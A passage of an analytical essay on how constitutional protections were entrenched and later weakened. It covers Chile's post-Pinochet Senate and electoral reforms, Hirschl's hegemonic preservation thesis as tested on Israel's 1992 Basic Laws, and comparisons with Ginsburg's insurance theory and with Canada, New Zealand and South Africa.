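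A simplified version shows why that matters. Suppose the median senator values a law at *q* − *d*², where *q* is its quality and *d* is its distance from his own position. The existing law is exactly where he wants it but badly made, so *d* = 0 and *q* = 0. He will reject a bill that only moves the law to the left. But if the bill also raises quality to 4, the president can move the law up to 2 units to the left and still get his vote. If a later bill raises quality to 9, the president can move the law to 3 units left of the senator's position. Each step requires a larger improvement than the last, so the law moves slowly, but the senator keeps agreeing to the changes.

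Londregan's *Legislative Politics and Chile's Transition Toward Democracy* (2000) concludes that the military's policy guarantees were not permanent. Policy could shift towards the elected president's position, though very slowly in some areas and even more slowly in others. It did so mainly through the strong presidency, which the drafters of the 1980 constitution had presumably designed with Pinochet in mind.

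The senators' alliances varied by issue. Human rights divided supporters and opponents of the military regime most sharply. On divorce and personal morality, Christian Democrats were close to the Independent Democratic Union (UDI), the harder-line right-wing party that Jaime Guzmán had founded, while the secular left was close to some of the designated senators. On labour law, alliances changed with the question. The votes cover only the first four years, when the designated senators were those who had taken their seats as Pinochet left office, so they don't show how later appointees behaved.

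### Why the right gave up the appointed seats

Aylwin and his successor, Eduardo Frei, tried at least four times to amend the remaining protections. Every attempt failed for lack of votes on the right, especially from the UDI. Opponents of the appointed seats also complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, arguing that the seats meant Chile's elections were no longer genuine. The Commission found against Chile in 1999, but the appointed senators stayed for six more years.

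In July 2000, prominent senators from both right-wing parties proposed abolishing the designated seats. A common explanation is that the appointments had begun to go to their opponents. The 1980 rules gave the power of appointment to offices, and the people in those offices had changed. When the first group's terms ended in 1998, Frei chose Edgardo Boeninger, who had been one of Aylwin's chief ministers, and Augusto Parra, a former university rector from a Concertación party. The Supreme Court's choices included Enrique Silva Cimma, Aylwin's former foreign minister. Frei had served six years as president, so in March 2000 he became a senator for life under the clause that had seemed to fit only Pinochet.

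The table counts each unelected senator with the side to which he was politically closer.

| Date | Right: elected + unelected | Concertación: elected + unelected |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 22 + 0 = 22 |
| March 1998 | 18 + 7 = 25 | 20 + 3 = 23 |
| March 2000 | 18 + 7 = 25 | 20 + 4 = 24 |
| After Pinochet resigned his seat in July 2002 | 18 + 6 = 24 | 20 + 4 = 24 |

The right's advantage among unelected senators had fallen from nine to two. President Ricardo Lagos, a socialist, would finish his six-year term in March 2006 and become a senator for life. If nothing else changed, his seat would give the Concertación a majority of 25 to 24.

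The explanation is right about the direction, but it doesn't show that the right gained by abolition. Without any unelected senators, the Concertación would still have led by 20 to 18. I think the right's ability to block laws and amendments matters more here, though the sponsors may have had other reasons in mind. In a Senate of 38, it took 17 votes to stop an organic law, 16 to stop an ordinary amendment and 13 to stop one that needed two thirds. With 18 elected senators, the right could lose every designated seat and still veto anything that required a special majority. The two-seat districts, which Lagos's reform left in place, made this possible.

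Fuentes (2015), in *Shifting the Status Quo*, likewise explains the right's shift by short-term calculation in a much-changed political context. The right's candidate had come within three points of beating Lagos in January 2000, and a party that hopes to govern benefits less from generals it cannot dismiss. Pinochet had also become an embarrassment after his arrest in London in 1998 and the discovery of his secret foreign bank accounts in 2004. In return, the right obtained a Congress that was stronger against the president, because its bill provided for investigatory commissions and a power to question ministers.

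The Senate merged the right's bill with one from the Concertación, which added the power to dismiss commanders. It approved the combined bill in November 2004, after four years of negotiation, and the reform became law in August 2005. The reform abolished the designated and life seats from March 2006, let the president remove the heads of the armed forces and the Carabineros, and made the Security Council purely advisory. The Council also lost its seats on the Constitutional Tribunal, which now has ten members chosen by the president, Congress and the Supreme Court.

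### The end of the binominal system

The 2005 reform made the binominal system harder to remove, because a transitional article required three fifths of all members to change it instead of the four sevenths that applied to other organic laws. The political theorist Camila Vergara, in New Left Review, argues that Lagos left the system in place because it had come to benefit his own coalition. That benefit came mainly at the expense of smaller parties. The two big coalitions had nearly equal support, so each could expect about half the seats. The Communist Party, which ran outside both, won none until it allied with the Concertación in 2009.

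After the 2013 elections, Michelle Bachelet's centre-left coalition held 21 of the 38 Senate seats, two short of the three fifths needed to change the electoral law. Independents and a small group that had left National Renewal supplied the missing votes, and the new law took effect in May 2015. Chileans first voted under it in November 2017. ElectionGuide, an online database of elections, lists 155 deputies from 28 districts of three to eight seats, and 50 senators from 15 districts of two to five seats.

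Both systems use the D'Hondt formula, which divides each list's votes by one, two, three and so on and gives the seats to the largest results. Vergara criticizes the reform for keeping this formula because it favours large lists. But the number of seats per district also strongly affects the result. In western Santiago in 1989, the two-seat rule gave each side one seat. Under the same formula, the same votes would have given the Concertación three seats to two in a five-seat district, and five to three in an eight-seat district.

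### Two attempts to replace the constitution

Bachelet also tried and failed to replace the whole constitution. Her successor, Sebastián Piñera, opposed the idea until October 2019, when a rise in Santiago's metro fares set off mass protests across the country. On 15 November most of the main parties agreed to hold a plebiscite on whether to replace it. In the vote, on 25 October 2020, 78.3% chose a new constitution and 79% wanted a fully elected convention to write it.

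Piñera's government had insisted that the convention approve every article by two thirds because it expected right-wing parties to hold a blocking minority. Negretto (2021), in *Deepening Democracy?*, reports that the right won only 37 of the 155 seats in May 2021, short of the 52 needed to block an article. Independents won 48, many of them on lists to the left of the established parties.

Voters rejected the convention's draft on 4 September 2022 by 62% to 38%. Rinke and Kressel (2022), in *How Augusto Pinochet's Constitution Came into Existence*, list the usual explanations: a text that many found too progressive and convoluted, inexperienced members, and an aggressive campaign against it. García-Huidobro (2023), in *Elite non-cooperation in polarized democracies*, partly blames the design of the 2020 referendum. Voting was voluntary in 2020 but compulsory in 2022, raising turnout from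 about 7.5 million to 13 million. New voters can't be the whole explanation, since the number voting in favour fell from about 5.9 million to 4.9 million.

The second attempt had the opposite political slant. José Antonio Kast's Republican Party, which was to the right of UDI and had not wanted a new constitution, came first in the 7 May 2023 election for a constitutional council. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Chile*, this result gave the party a veto over the draft and, together with the established right, control of its contents. On 17 December voters rejected the council's text as well, by 55.8% to 44.2%.

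The two votes don't show whether most Chileans consented to the old constitution or merely disliked the alternatives more, because each vote compared it with one draft and nobody could vote for a third option. Suppose the same people voted both times and did not change their minds. Then 38% preferred the left's draft to the existing text and 44% preferred the right's. The share who preferred the existing text to both drafts could be anywhere from 18%, if these were entirely different people, to 56%, if the two groups overlapped as much as possible.

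Unlike the plebiscite of 1980, those of 2022 and 2023 were free, and in both a majority chose to live with the existing constitution for the time being. But by 2022 it no longer had designated senators, protected commanders or the rule that gave every district two seats. Any consent voters gave was to the amended constitution, and is little evidence of support for the one the junta wrote.

### The majorities in force

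Meanwhile, Congress lowered the special majorities. A reform of 23 August 2022, twelve days before the first draft went to the voters, set a single threshold of four sevenths of all members for every constitutional amendment. Another reform, in January 2023, reduced the requirement for organic laws to a majority of all members. Calculated for the present 50-seat Senate, the changes in the number of votes required are as follows.

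| Decision | Old rule: votes to pass / to block | Present rule: votes to pass / to block |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments to the best-protected chapters | 34 / 17 | 29 / 22 |
| Other amendments | 30 / 21 | 29 / 22 |
| Organic laws | 29 / 22 | 26 / 25 |

The 1980 constitution is still in force in late 2026, and amending it requires these majorities. The timing of the first reform also weakens the idea that voters were choosing to keep the old restrictions when they rejected the draft in September 2022, because by then they could reject it knowing that the existing text had become easier to amend.

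### Delay, or the price of a peaceful transition

In the *Conclusion* to his book, Londregan describes the protections as temporary guarantees that the military imposed as a condition of the transition. Montes and Vial, who are also fairly hopeful about the protections, add that breaking the constitution after the defeat of 1988 would have badly damaged the regime at home and abroad. Navia argues in *If You Can Fix It, Why Replace it?* that reform was difficult but happened repeatedly, and that Chile built a working democracy under a constitution meant to prevent one.

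Couso (2021), in *Chile's 'Procedurally Regulated' Constitution-Making*, argues that democracy returned in spite of the constitution. In his view, Chile had a long democratic tradition before the dictatorship began in 1973 and could return to it without much trouble. He also points out that none of the constitution's 43 amendments passed without the right's consent. The number of amendments is therefore a poor measure of how freely the majority could change the rules.

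The dates help reconcile the two readings. Pinochet commanded the army until March 1998 and had threatened to end the transition if anyone touched his men. Until then, some protections may plausibly have helped keep the military from intervening, though the concessions of 1989 suggest that it would have settled for fewer. The argument is much weaker after 1998. The designated senators sat for another eight years, Chileans elected a Congress under the two-seat rule as late as 2013, and the two-thirds threshold lasted until 2022. In this later period, the protections served parties that wanted to keep a veto and, at times, a Concertación that had adapted to them.

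## Hirschl's hegemonic preservation thesis and Israel's Basic Laws of 1992

The Constitutional Tribunal was only one of several devices that protected Chile's outgoing officers. In *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* (2004), Ran Hirschl, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, looks at elites, mostly in established democracies, who relied mainly on courts. Typically a parliament adopted a bill of rights, judges gained or extended the power of judicial review (setting aside laws that conflict with the constitution), and the politicians responsible called the change an advance for human rights. Hirschl thinks these politicians were usually protecting their own interests from elected majorities, which he calls hegemonic preservation.

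### Who gains when decisions move to courts

Hirschl asks why politicians would give judges the power of judicial review. Courts have no budget or police to enforce their rulings, yet judicial review limits what a government can do, so politicians who grant this power seem to act against their own interests. He assumes, unless there is evidence otherwise, that they expect to gain more than they lose.

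Three groups can gain from constitutional reform that strengthens the courts. Political elites who are losing ground in elected bodies can move decisions to the courts, where their opponents' votes count for less. Business elites can use constitutional rights, especially to property and to practise a trade, against regulation and collective bargaining. Supreme court judges gain influence at home and prestige among judges abroad. But business elites and judges want these things nearly all the time, so their wishes can't explain why a reform happens when it does. In Hirschl's account, reform happens when the politicians, who have the most freedom of action to lose, change their minds about it.

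The politicians change their minds about judicial review when a group that has long dominated parliament starts losing influence to groups that used to have little. While the old group still has the votes to pass laws, it writes rights into the constitution and lets judges enforce them. It knows the courts better than its rivals do, because it includes much of the legal profession, the managerial class and the urban intelligentsia. The rights will restrict its own governments too, but it accepts this because it expects them to restrict its rivals more.

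Hirschl argued in *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000) that an elite threatened in elected bodies will empower the courts only if two further conditions hold. The public must regard the judges as impartial and upright, which makes their rulings hard to attack, and the judges must be likely to rule, by and large, as the elite would wish. In 2004 he added that the elite should largely control judicial appointments.

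Hirschl also notes that politicians sometimes hand over to courts disputes in which any decision would lose them support, such as those over abortion in the United States or who counts as a Jew in Israel. A secure government might do this as readily as a threatened one, so such cases are weak evidence of hegemonic preservation.

### The explanations Hirschl rejects

The spread of democracy does not fully explain the rise of courts. Hirschl accepts that the two are correlated, as many scholars had noted of southern Europe in the 1970s, Latin America in the 1980s and eastern Europe in the 1990s. A democracy needs an umpire when parties disagree about the rules. But new democracies gave their courts very different amounts of power, and several countries, including Israel, strengthened their courts without any change of regime.

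A second group of explanations treats bills of rights as a sign of maturity. On this view, nations learned after the Second World War that majorities can be tyrannical and decided to restrain themselves. Hirschl includes the self-binding argument in this group, citing Elster's 1979 book, and objects that it can't explain why Israelis would guard against their own imperfections in 1992 and not ten years earlier. He also doubts that judicial review is a good measure of commitment to rights, because the Netherlands resisted it until very recently and individual freedom fared no worse there than in the United States.

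Functional explanations hold that courts fill a gap when politics stops working. Israel was a favourite example because it was divided between secular and religious Jews and between Jews and non-Jews, and its two electoral blocs were close to deadlock from the late 1970s. Hirschl replies that a country too divided to govern itself should also have trouble adopting a bill of rights. He also objects that these explanations leave out the people who choose to make the reform for reasons of their own.

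Economists add that constitutional limits reassure investors, much as China's leaders needed to reassure their farmers in Elster's example. But prosperous democracies had reassured investors for decades without judicial review. Hirschl takes insurance theory more seriously. According to this theory, parties unsure of winning the next election create strong courts to protect whoever loses. But he finds it too narrow for Israel, where government and opposition politicians promoted the reform together.

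Hirschl's point about dates is good, but it also applies to his own thesis. A threat to an elite can last for decades, so the threat alone doesn't explain why the elite acted in a particular year.

### Israel's old elite and its rivals

Israel had no bill of rights for its first 44 years. Sapir (2009), in *Constitutional revolutions*, writes that the Declaration of Independence promised a constitution by October 1948. The assembly that was elected to write it also became the ordinary parliament, the Knesset, so its members had to decide whether to limit their own power. David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, firmly opposed a constitution that would rank above ordinary laws, as did many in his party, Mapai, the forerunner of Labour. The opposition parties generally favoured one. In 1950 the Knesset adopted a compromise proposed by a member, Yizhar Harari, under which a committee would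 draft the constitution a chapter at a time, each as a Basic Law. Over the next four decades the Knesset passed several Basic Laws on the machinery of government, but every attempt to pass one on rights failed.

This early refusal suits Hirschl's argument. Mapai expected to go on governing, so a constitution would mainly have restrained Mapai.

*Ran Hirschl, Towards Juristocracy* (Moure, 2005), a review of Hirschl's full-length book on the thesis, describes how the secular, middle-class Ashkenazi Jews (those of European origin) who had dominated the Knesset were losing influence by the mid-1980s. They were losing it mainly to religious Mizrahi Jews, whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa. According to the review, Israel was also opening its economy to world markets, which gave business a reason to want protection against the state.

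The elite in Hirschl's account spans several parties. The reformers came from Likud, the right-wing party that led the government in 1992; Labour, then the main opposition; and Meretz, a smaller left-wing party. These parties were longstanding rivals, but Hirschl argues that their reformers represented the same secular middle class.

Sapir explains the politicians' reasoning. Labour lost power for the first time in 1977, and afterwards no governing party could count on staying in office, so each had less reason to keep parliament unrestrained. But all members of a parliament share an interest in its power. Sapir thinks secular members put this interest aside when they began to fear that people with quite different values would take over the Knesset.

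Sapir's examples of the rising parties are Shas, which represents traditional Mizrahi Jews, and two parties of immigrants from the former Soviet Union. The immigrant parties did not exist in 1992, and Shas had won only six of the 120 seats at the previous election. Its best result, 17 seats, came in 1999. If the old elite was responding to a threat from these parties, it was mostly one it expected in the future. That is plausible, since anyone could follow the demographic trends, but an expectation is much harder to date and document than an election defeat like that of 1977.

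### The two laws of March 1992

The Knesset passed both laws in the last weeks before an election.

| Basic Law | Rights protected | Vote | Needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Occupation (3 March) | choice of occupation or trade | 23 to 0 | 61 of 120 members |
| Human Dignity and Liberty (17 March) | dignity, liberty, property, privacy, entering and leaving Israel | 32 to 21, 1 abstention | a majority of those voting |

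Each law also allows the state to restrict the rights it lists only through a statute that fits the state's values, has a worthy purpose and goes no further than necessary. By Elster's measure, the first law is an extreme case, since 23 members adopted a text that only 61 could change.

In practice, though, 61 votes is a low barrier. A government with a parliamentary majority already has them, so the rule mostly prevents changes when few members are present. In 1994, after the Supreme Court had questioned the government's refusal to license imports of non-kosher meat, religious parties demanded a way around the new right. The Knesset rewrote the Basic Law so that 61 members could pass a statute that conflicted with it, for up to four years at a time, and used the new clause for the meat ban. The 61-vote rule gave far less protection than Chile's special majorities, so anyone hoping to entrench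 something in Israel in 1992 had to rely on the judges.

The sponsors' tactics explain why the laws passed in 1992 better than the threat does. Earlier bills had tried to cover every right at once. Sapir describes how the sponsors instead split the bill into parts and put forward only the least controversial rights. They left out equality, freedom of expression and freedom of religion, and accepted wording that described Israel as both Jewish and democratic. Amnon Rubinstein, the legal scholar and Knesset member who proposed Human Dignity and Liberty, later wrote that without the split it would have failed like its predecessors.

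### What the Court claimed in 1995

The Supreme Court had protected rights long before 1992. It interpreted statutes as compatible with those rights wherever the wording allowed, and required officials to show that the Knesset had explicitly authorized any infringement. But it would not strike down a clearly worded law for violating a right. Under the doctrine of the time, a Basic Law outranked ordinary laws only where it was entrenched. Sapir concludes that the Basic Law on Freedom of Occupation should have allowed judicial review, but the one on Human Dignity and Liberty should not have.

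In the Mizrahi Bank case, decided in November 1995, creditors including the bank challenged a Knesset law that reduced the debts of farming cooperatives. They argued that it violated their property rights under Human Dignity and Liberty. The judges upheld the law, but a majority changed the doctrine by holding that both Basic Laws ranked above ordinary legislation and that courts could therefore invalidate statutes that broke them.

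Aharon Barak, the Court's president, reasoned that the Knesset is both the legislature and the heir to the constituent assembly elected to write a constitution. He argued that it acts as the constituent assembly when it passes a Basic Law, so the law becomes part of the constitution regardless of the size of the majority. Justice Mishael Cheshin forcefully disagreed, and former judges of the Court, including its former president Moshe Landau, later attacked the ruling. According to Sapir, Barak conceded that before this judgment people could still claim that no constitutional revolution had taken place. By 2009 the Court had struck down five laws and extended constitutional status to the older Basic Laws.

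### How the judges used the new rights

If elites moved power to courts because they expected friendly rulings, the rulings should favor their interests. Moure reports Hirschl's finding that 80 to 90% of bill of rights cases in the highest courts of Israel, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa concerned negative rights, meaning freedom from state interference, as in criminal procedure or free expression. These claims succeeded far more often than claims to collective rights or to positive rights such as housing or health care. In Canada and Israel, litigants also used the new rights to weaken unions' existing protections.

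The share of cases proves little by itself, because people sue over the rights they have. McClain and Fleming (2005), in *Constitutionalism, Judicial Review, and Progressive Change*, quote Hirschl's observation that Israel's reform put the state under no positive constitutional obligation to promote basic health care, housing or education for all. The drafters' choice to leave out such rights may support his thesis, but it also guarantees that the case count is skewed toward the rights they included.

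The Court's treatment of rights missing from the text is better evidence. The Basic Laws mention neither equality nor free expression, but Sapir notes that the judges adopted a way of reading such rights into "human dignity". Barak also tied property to dignity, because it gives people security and lets them act on their own will. But in a passage that McClain and Fleming take from Hirschl's book, Barak called education, health care and social welfare very important rights that were "not, so it seems, part of 'human dignity'". Rabin and Shany criticize the same reluctance in *The Israeli Unfinished Constitutional Revolution*. The drafters had left out both equality and health care, so the wording can't explain why the judges supplied only equality.

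This fits Hirschl's condition that judges share the elite's outlook. It also fits a belief, common among lawyers of many political views, that judges should not write the welfare budget. The Court's position shifted somewhat in 2012, when it held that dignity includes a minimum standard of living and on that ground struck down a rule that denied income support to people who owned or regularly used a car.

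Hirschl also points out that inequality rose in Israel after the reform. McClain and Fleming suggest that a worldwide turn toward free markets may be the main cause of the developments he blames on courts. They also think he defines progress too narrowly, focusing on economic redistribution and leaving out gains for women, though their examples come mainly from Canada and South Africa. In the Mizrahi Bank case, the creditors persuaded the court that judges can enforce property rights against the Knesset, but the farmers kept their debt relief.

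### Whether the legislators knew

Only 54 of the 120 Knesset members took part in the vote on the Basic Law on Human Dignity and Liberty, and the press barely covered it. Six years later, the Israeli journal *Azure* (1998) wrote that most Israelis had still not noticed the constitutional revolution. Some politicians later said that the law's sponsors had tricked them.

Their best evidence is what Uriel Lynn of Likud, who chaired the committee in charge of the bill, told the Knesset: "We are not shifting the weight to the Supreme Court." He added that if judges misread the law, the Knesset could change it. In committee, Avraham Ravitz, an ultra-Orthodox member, had worried about laws on marriage and the Sabbath, and Lynn had assured him that the bill did not give the Supreme Court power to repeal laws. Lynn and Rubinstein later explained that Lynn had meant only that no special constitutional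 court would have this power exclusively. Sapir rejects this explanation because it would not have answered Ravitz's worry.

Some religious politicians did see a danger. Yitzhak Levi, leader of the National Religious Party, said he had asked for a reference to the principles of the Declaration of Independence to stop judges from striking down the Law of Return, which gives every Jew the right to become a citizen. But he had also told the committee that, as he understood it, the Basic Law on occupations did not purport to cancel any other law. Sapir therefore prefers a milder version of the charge, that the sponsors knew more constitutional law than their colleagues and made no special effort to explain what might follow.

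If the religious members misunderstood the laws, that supports Hirschl's thesis, because it explains how a threatened elite got its reform past the people it was meant to restrain. The thesis fits less well if the sponsors misunderstood the laws too. Haim Ramon, who had led Labour's members in the Knesset in 1992, said in 1998 that neither he nor even Rubinstein had imagined the Court's interpretation, and he called the result an "incidental constitutional revolution". The Court's new power was controversial by then, so he had some reason to play down his part in it. But if he was being candid, the sponsors were hoping for a much smaller change than they got.

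Woods (2009), in *The Ideational Foundations of Israel's "Constitutional Revolution"*, argues that the Court gained power over decades, mainly through its own initiative, because its judges were deeply committed to liberal rights. She argues that electoral strategy mattered less. Michelman, in *Israel's "Constitutional Revolution"*, discusses a book by Daniel Friedmann that likewise treats the Court's reading of the two Basic Laws as part of a larger shift of power from elected leaders to judges and officials.

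Hirschl can answer that judges are one of the three groups in his thesis. But he says politicians drive the process, and in Israel they contributed fairly little. They passed two short laws, only one of which was entrenched, and judges who faced no electoral threat turned both into a constitution.

Sapir thinks that several causes worked together, including a crisis of public trust in politicians, though he finds no sign that the public debated the laws or knew what was in them. The elites' fears explain why secular members were willing to weaken their own parliament, but it takes compromise and confusion to explain why religious members let it happen. This seems about right, and it means that hegemonic preservation only partly explains what happened in Israel, where Hirschl has some of his best evidence.

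### The fight over appointments, 2023 to 2026

Sapir also doubts that the thesis generalizes well beyond Israel. In most countries politicians influence or control the choice of judges, so an old elite's allies on the bench retire and its opponents eventually replace them. In Israel, a committee of nine, including three Supreme Court judges, chooses judges. By established practice, nobody joined the Court against the wishes of all three. Judges who shared the old elite's values could therefore keep out candidates who did not.

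That protection weakened in 2008, when the Knesset required seven of the committee's nine votes for appointments to the Supreme Court. The three judges could still block an appointment, but a governing coalition now usually had the three votes to do so too, and could demand candidates it liked. The Court gradually became more conservative.

In January 2023 a new government of Likud, ultra-Orthodox and far-right religious parties announced a plan to give the coalition control of the committee and to let 61 members of the Knesset override the Court. After months of mass protest it had passed only part of the plan. In July 2023 the Knesset amended a Basic Law to stop judges from overturning ministers' decisions on the ground that they were extremely unreasonable. The Court struck the amendment down on 1 January 2024 by eight votes to seven, and twelve of the fifteen judges held that they could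 review Basic Laws in extreme cases. The Knesset had needed no more than 61 votes to change any Basic Law on rights in 1992, but after this ruling the Court could strike down some changes however large the majority behind them.

Critics of the Court have drawn on Hirschl's theory. A commentary from the Canadian Institute for Jewish Research, for example, calls the decision hyper-activist and uses the theory to explain it. Much of the conflict does seem to fit the theory. Parties representing groups that once had little power attacked the Court and made judicial appointments an early target, while secular middle-class Israelis protested in large numbers to defend it.

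But the Century Foundation, an American think tank, places the campaign partly in a wider pattern of populist attacks on judges, with Hungary and Poland among its examples. A government that dislikes restraint may attack a strong court regardless of who built it or why. Likud's role is also hard to reconcile with Hirschl's thesis, since Lynn and other Likud members helped pass the laws of 1992 and Likud ministers led the attack in 2023. Hirschl could correctly say that the party's secular liberals had lost control of it, but his thesis did not predict that.

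In March 2025 the Knesset changed the committee after all. The law replaces the Bar Association's two members with one lawyer chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. It also ends the judges' veto over Supreme Court appointments and gives each political side a veto. It was to apply only from the next Knesset, whose election was due by late October 2026. Most polls in early 2025 showed the coalition losing its majority, so its members were voting for a veto they might soon need in opposition. Opposition leaders promised to repeal the law if they won, for which 61 votes would be enough.

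## Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and Turkey as tests of Hirschl's thesis

Insurance theory, the main rival to Hirschl's thesis, would easily explain why Israel's coalition voted in 2025 for a veto over judges that it might soon need in opposition. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, the American law professor Tom Ginsburg (2002) argues that politicians writing a constitution want strong judges if they may soon be out of power. A court gives the losers of an election somewhere to challenge what the winners do, and it costs much less to run than a second house of parliament.

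Ginsburg contrasts this theory with the self-binding explanation, in which parties create courts to make their own promises believable. If that explanation is right, the largest party would need a strong court most, because everyone else would be afraid of that party, whereas if courts are insurance, it needs one least, because it expects to govern.

### What a strong court costs and what it is worth

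Ginsburg multiplies the probability that politicians will lose an election by the average harm they would suffer from losing it. If the result is larger than what they give up by letting judges check the government, they will choose judicial review. In a slightly fuller version, what they give up counts only while their party is in office.

Suppose a governing party has a chance *r* of re-election. If it stays in office, a strong court will block some of its laws, a loss of 4 units. If it goes into opposition, the same court will block some of its rivals' laws, a gain of 6 units. The party expects to gain from creating the court when 6(1 − *r*) is greater than 4*r*, that is, when *r* is below 60%.

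| Chance of re-election | Expected value in opposition | Expected cost in office | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.2 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 40% | 3.6 | 1.6 | +2.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 0.8 | +4.0 |

The break-even point depends on how much the court would help the party in opposition and harm it in government. If defeated ministers are likely to face trumped-up charges, protection in opposition might be worth 16 units instead of 6, and the party would want the court if its chance of re-election were below 80%. Sympathetic judges have a similar effect. If they would harm the party by only 1 unit while it governs, and protection were still worth 6, the party would want the court if its chance were below about 86%. Ginsburg accepts this point, which brings his theory close to Hirschl's.

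France is one of his examples. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle, confident of winning elections, designed a constitution around his own popularity. Its Constitutional Council could review laws only before they took effect, and only when a few senior office-holders asked. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party governed in a coalition, gave minority groups of legislators the right to request review too. Ginsburg and Versteeg describe in *Models of Constitutional Review* how, after the Socialists came to power in 1981, the Council held back their more radical plans.

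The theory also does well in new democracies, as Hirschl concedes. Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) compares three Asian cases. One party dominated Taiwan's transition, and its court stayed fairly weak, while South Korea had three parties of roughly equal strength and created a strong court. Mongolia's former communists were strong but could not dictate terms, and its court was between the two in strength. Hirschl adds that Greece, where one party held over 70% of the seats when the country wrote its constitution in the 1970s, did not adopt review of laws comparable to what Spain and Portugal adopted at about the same time.

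### Where the theories differ

Hirschl objects that insurance theory reduces politics to competition between parties. Yet Ginsburg claims Israel as a case of insurance, citing the same threats to the secular elite that Hirschl cites. (Ginsburg also overstates the Basic Laws of 1992 when he writes that they explicitly empowered the Court to void legislation.) Both theories predict a stronger court when an old elite is losing votes. They differ on three other points.

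| | Insurance theory | Hegemonic preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Whoever loses the next election | A social group with better access to the courts than its rivals |
| Who picks the judges | No single party | Largely the old elite and its allies |
| When reform comes | When the next election is in doubt or looks lost | When a long-dominant group is losing ground to outsiders, whichever of its parties is in office |

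The method of choosing judges is probably the most useful of these for telling the theories apart. Ginsburg thinks politicians who expect to lose will avoid highly partisan methods of appointment, because they will not be in office to fill vacancies. If the president alone chose every judge, for example, the insurance would be almost worthless to everyone else.

### Canada's Charter and its override clause

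Canada added the Charter of Rights and Freedoms to its constitution in April 1982, under Pierre Trudeau's Liberal government. Hirschl describes it as part of a strategic response by English-speaking, business-oriented federalists to Quebec separatism and to the country's changing population. Quebec had elected a separatist government in 1976, and in a referendum in May 1980 about 40% of its voters supported negotiating a form of independence.

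The Charter did interfere with one of that government's main policies. In 1977 Quebec had restricted access to English-language schools. The Charter gave many of the affected families a right to schooling in English, and the Supreme Court struck down the restriction in 1984. The federal government also chooses all nine Supreme Court judges, although three must come from Quebec, so the Charter's drafters could expect to influence how judges read it.

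Hirschl's description of the elite is less convincing. Trudeau was a bilingual Montrealer whose party had won 74 of Quebec's 75 seats in 1980. He had proposed a charter of rights in 1968, as minister of justice, when separatists were far from power and his own party was about to win a majority. The separatist threat may explain why he succeeded in 1982, but he wanted a charter long before that threat became serious. He also wanted one before he started losing elections, which counts against insurance theory.

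Section 33 of the Canadian Charter poses the greatest difficulty for Hirschl's thesis. It allows the federal parliament or a provincial legislature to declare, by simple majority, that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. These include freedom of expression and religion, rights in criminal procedure, and equality. A declaration lapses after five years, but the legislature can renew it. If threatened elites wanted to stop elected majorities from deciding these questions, it is odd that they let those majorities override the rights.

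Quebec has used the clause more than any other province. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that Quebec could not require commercial signs to be in French only, the province invoked section 33 and kept the rule for outdoor signs. It invoked the section again in 2019 for a law that bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The clause thus serves Quebec's majority, which the Charter was supposedly meant to contain.

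Hirschl can partly answer by pointing to the rights that section 33 does not cover. No legislature can override the right to vote, the right to move between provinces, or minority-language rights, including those on schooling. These rights mattered most to Trudeau's plan for holding the country together. He conceded the override to win the consent of provincial premiers, several of them from the west, who distrusted judges. The federal government therefore entrenched the rights it cared about most and gave up full protection for the rest.

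The business side of the argument is weaker, since the Charter contains no right to property. Some provinces had objected to one.

### New Zealand's ordinary statute

*The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* treats New Zealand as one of four constitutional revolutions, along with Israel, Canada and South Africa. But the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 is an ordinary statute, which parliament passed by simple majority and can repeal the same way. Section 4 bars courts from striking down or refusing to apply a law because it conflicts with the Act. Judges must prefer an interpretation that respects the rights in the Act when a law's wording allows it, and the attorney-general must warn parliament when a bill appears to breach those rights.

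The Act is no harder to change than other laws, so it entrenches nothing. New Zealand does entrench a few provisions of electoral law, such as the voting age, which Parliament can change only with the votes of 75% of its members or a majority in a referendum. But the section that sets the 75% requirement is not itself entrenched, so a simple majority in Parliament could legally repeal it first, much as in Elster's Polish example.

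The Act's history fits neither theory well. In 1985 the Labour government proposed a bill of rights that would have ranked above other laws, let courts strike down statutes and required a 75% vote to amend. Critics objected to giving judges so much power, and the government retreated. In August 1990 it passed a weaker version that barred courts from overturning laws. Nearly everyone expected Labour to lose the election two months later, and it lost badly. If Labour had wanted insurance against that defeat, it should have wanted the stronger version more in 1990 than in 1985. A government trying to protect an old elite through the courts is also unlikely to have denied them the power to overturn laws.

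Hirschl also says that free-market interests in New Zealand supported giving judges more power. Labour had been opening the economy quickly since 1984, but the Bill of Rights Act, like Canada's Charter, contains no right to property.

Judges did gain some influence. In 1994 the Court of Appeal allowed people to claim compensation from the state when officials breached their rights. In 2018, in a case about a ban on voting by prisoners, the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could formally declare a statute inconsistent with the Act. Such a declaration may embarrass a parliament that ignores it, but the statute stays in force. Prisoners serving less than three years regained the vote only when parliament changed the law in 2020.

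### South Africa: an agreed framework

South Africa's National Party, which had built apartheid, opposed judicial review for decades. Hirschl recalls that Paul Kruger, a nineteenth-century Boer president, had called it "a principle invented by the Devil". In 1986, two years after declaring that a bill of rights did not suit Afrikaner tradition, the minister of justice asked the South African Law Commission to study human rights. The Commission, which had no black members, recommended an entrenched bill of rights in 1989, and President F. W. de Klerk endorsed the idea in February 1990. By then it was clear that repression could not save apartheid and that free elections would bring the African National Congress (ANC) to power. Roelf Meyer, the government's chief negotiator, later said that the government had wanted individual rights and a constitutional court, and that it got them.

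The parties wrote South Africa's constitution in two stages. An interim constitution, adopted in 1993, governed the first free election, in April 1994. It contained 34 constitutional principles that the final text had to follow, including a supreme constitution, enforceable rights, independent judges, special majorities for amendments and real powers for the provinces. The two houses of the new parliament then sat together as a Constitutional Assembly of 490 members to write the final text. They had to pass it by a two-thirds majority, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that it complied with the principles.

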